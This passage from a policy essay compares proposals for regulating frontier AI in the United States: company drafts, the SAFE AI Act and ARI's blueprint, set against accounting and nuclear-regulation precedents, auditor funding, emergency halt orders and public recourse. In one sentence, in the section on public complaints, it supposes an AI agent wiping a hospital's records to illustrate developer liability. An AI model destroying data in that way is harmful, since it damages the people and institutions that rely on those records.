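The companies' own drafts give some idea of the rules they would write. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains that OpenAI's June blueprint for federal regulation would require government tests before release, but the testers could not block a model, and if they missed a deadline the developer could go ahead. Khan also warns that an agency that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, similarly criticises a draft bill that Anthropic circulated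 to lawmakers and Politico published in October. He judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Khan notes that Anthropic's June proposal, by contrast, would have let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. A company may sincerely favour strict rules in principle but find reasons to soften them once lawmakers start drafting.

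### What accountants learned

Gadinis answers the objection with the history of accounting. In 1973 the profession's organisations set up a committee in London to write international standards, which operated as a club for about 25 years. Then the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced the committee. Its members worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation that they did not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over appointments but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. The United States has its own board, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), with a similar design.

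The industry still funds FASB, but the companies that pay do not choose the board's members, set their salaries or vote on its rules. Since 2002, American law has strengthened this separation by requiring listed companies to pay a fee based on their size, so a company that dislikes a standard cannot stop paying. An industry can therefore fund a board without controlling it. A republican should approve of the separation because it removes the payers' power to punish the board instead of relying on their restraint.

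Such a board can still face heavy pressure. In 1993 FASB, which was independent of both business and government, proposed that companies count executives' stock options as an expense, which would have reduced companies' reported profits. Companies protested and persuaded politicians to intervene. The Senate condemned the plan by 88 votes to nine in 1994, and the board backed down. It imposed the rule in 2004, after the collapse of the energy company Enron had made lax accounting unpopular.

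AI would be a harder case than accounting. Thousands of listed companies use accounting standards, and investors with a great deal of money want the figures to be right. Only a few developers train frontier models, and nobody with comparable wealth has the same steady interest in honest safety tests, except perhaps the banks and insurers that the Treasury wanted to include. The accounting club also took 28 years to become an independent board, and changed only because it wanted something from the SEC. An AI standards board would need a government that refused to accept its work until it was independent, and in the United States that would be the government Gadinis is trying to keep at a distance.

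A reporting standard also settles less than a safety standard. Accounting rules determine how a company describes its profits, and investors then choose whether to buy its shares. A rule against releasing a model that can help an amateur make a virus determines what risk everybody else must live with. The board could reasonably write the standard for testing whether a model can do this and reporting the results, but Congress should decide what result is bad enough to stop a release.

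Separating the board from its funders still leaves the auditors with a conflict of interest. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. The White House is about to create a similar relationship. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October it set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence. The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A developer that hires its auditor can presumably also decline to renew the contract.

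*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), limits developers' influence over oversight better than the other plans. Developers would pay audit fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the auditors. No auditor could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer, and auditors would rotate. The government would do all the examinations until it certified that there were enough competent private auditors, and would always do some of them itself. Developers could advise on the standards but not write them.

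The Council on Foreign Relations article goes further on funding. It proposes using only neutral money to write the standards and spending the industry's contribution on shared testing tools. Neutral money is hard to find, because Congress has neglected even the statistics bureau and many of the foundations that care about AI safety owe their wealth to technology companies. Thomas's levy on companies that sell computing power is more practical, even though some of the largest, such as Google and Microsoft, also develop models. They could not withhold the money, because Congress would impose the levy by law, and they would pass the cost on to all their customers.

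Thomas also argues for a private body on practical grounds. He estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. A regulator that cannot afford the people it needs will depend on what companies tell it, so paying high salaries from a compulsory levy might reduce the industry's influence.

### The nuclear precedent

A regulator that resists both the president and the companies could still be too cautious. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, opposes a central AI regulator partly because AI is a general-purpose technology. On that view, an agency with the power to approve models would gain influence over medicine, teaching and almost every other use of software. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government license private certifiers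 instead. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the usual cautionary example for an independent AI regulator. Congress created it in 1974 because its predecessor both promoted and policed nuclear power, a conflict of interest Madison would have recognized. No reactor whose builders first applied for approval after the commission opened in 1975 entered commercial service until 2023. Rising costs, slower growth in electricity demand and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island explain much of this, so the regulator is not solely to blame.

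Still, the commission had a stronger incentive to prevent accidents than to approve reactors. A serious accident would have ended careers, but nobody blames a nuclear regulator for deaths from the smoke of a coal plant that a reactor might have replaced. Those deaths are as hard to trace as the crimes that community service prevents. Appointing officials who never face voters does not remove this bias, because they still fear blame. An AI regulator would have the same reason to hold back a model that could find a hospital's security flaws before criminals did.

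Congress eventually responded with hands-off control. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 told the nuclear commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. President Trump took a different approach in June 2025, dismissing Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a reason. Either step might speed up approvals. But anyone can read the Act and argue about whether the commission is obeying it, whereas the remaining commissioners have to guess what would get them fired.

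Several of the AI proposals contain checks on excessive caution. Sunstein would include a sentence or two in the law requiring his commission to weigh costs and benefits. The commission would then have to consider the patients and programmers harmed by a delay, but this would not settle how likely an attack is. OpenAI's deadline guarantees a decision, but anyone who can keep the testers short of staff would benefit from it. Khan observes that OpenAI's requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI could keep up. A better rule would give the testers one extension if they explained publicly why they needed it.

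Under ARI's plan the whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would make Congress exercise its hands-off control. But opponents could end the system just by preventing a vote, so a compulsory review at shorter intervals, without automatic expiry, might be safer.

### Powers that arrive before the rules

The advantage of a regulator in the Commerce Department over the other designs is that nobody would need to claim it was independent, so voters would know that the president was responsible for it. This is compatible with the republican argument, provided that Congress sets the standard and courts can check whether officials applied it. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting these conditions, since it alone would require models to meet government safety standards. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,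 the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) promises strong oversight with due process.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, but the Commerce Secretary would gain the power to issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed the Act in spring 2027, then until autumn 2028 the Secretary could halt models with few of the standards meant to guide such decisions in place. That would be much like the arrangement of June 2026, with a firmer legal basis. Developers would be no better able to predict what would trigger an order, and they would have lost their best argument against one in court.

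Khan finds the reverse problem in OpenAI's blueprint. State laws would lose their force as soon as Congress acted, but the tests and definitions meant to replace them could take years to write. In both cases the easy parts of a law take effect before the hard parts, so for a time someone has power, or companies have freedom, without a rule to govern it.

Congress could fix the emergency power by limiting how long an order lasts without a judge's approval. ARI's blueprint allows only named senior officials to issue an order, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would have to rule quickly, and the order would stay in force until it did, up to a fixed limit. The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

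Under such a rule, the letter Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June would have expired at 5:21 p.m. on Monday unless Lutnick had gone to court. He would have had to show a judge the Amazon report, in private if necessary, and Anthropic could have answered with its evidence that GPT-5.5 found the same flaws. The models might still have stayed offline for the full 18 days, but the government would have had to defend its reasons to a judge, whom the president could not dismiss because federal judges serve for life. This protection survives *Slaughter* and works just as well when the regulator is an ordinary government department.

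### A complaint from someone who is not a company

Every design lets a developer challenge an adverse decision before some tribunal, but a member of the public who thinks the regulator has approved a dangerous model has no comparable recourse. They could comment on draft rules, though few people do, and a court would probably rule that they cannot sue over a risk everyone shares. The FINRA-style designs are the weakest on this point. FINRA itself is not subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so the public might be unable to learn the test results under a similar AI regulator.

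The SAFE AI Act would partly make up for this by making developers liable when a model acts against other people in ways nobody intended. If an AI agent wiped a hospital's records, the hospital could sue without having to persuade any official that the model should have been stopped. Ball's scheme would give up some of this protection by granting developers immunity from certain lawsuits if they join. To give developers a reason to choose careful certifiers, he would take the immunity away from every developer that a negligent certifier had approved.

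The Act would also leave states free to set stronger rules, an arrangement Jacobs calls "a floor – not a ceiling". Californians ignored by Congress could turn to their state legislature, much as Tasmanians who lost in their own parliament turned to the United Nations. Developers would face several sets of rules, but several regulators are harder to capture than one, and a president can dismiss only the federal one.

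Lawsuits come after the damage, and a company that caused an epidemic could never pay for it. To let people object earlier, Congress could allow state attorneys general, or any group that collected enough signatures, to ask the regulator to examine a particular model. The regulator would have to publish an answer within a month. It could still say no, but a court could review whether its reasons matched the standard Congress had set.
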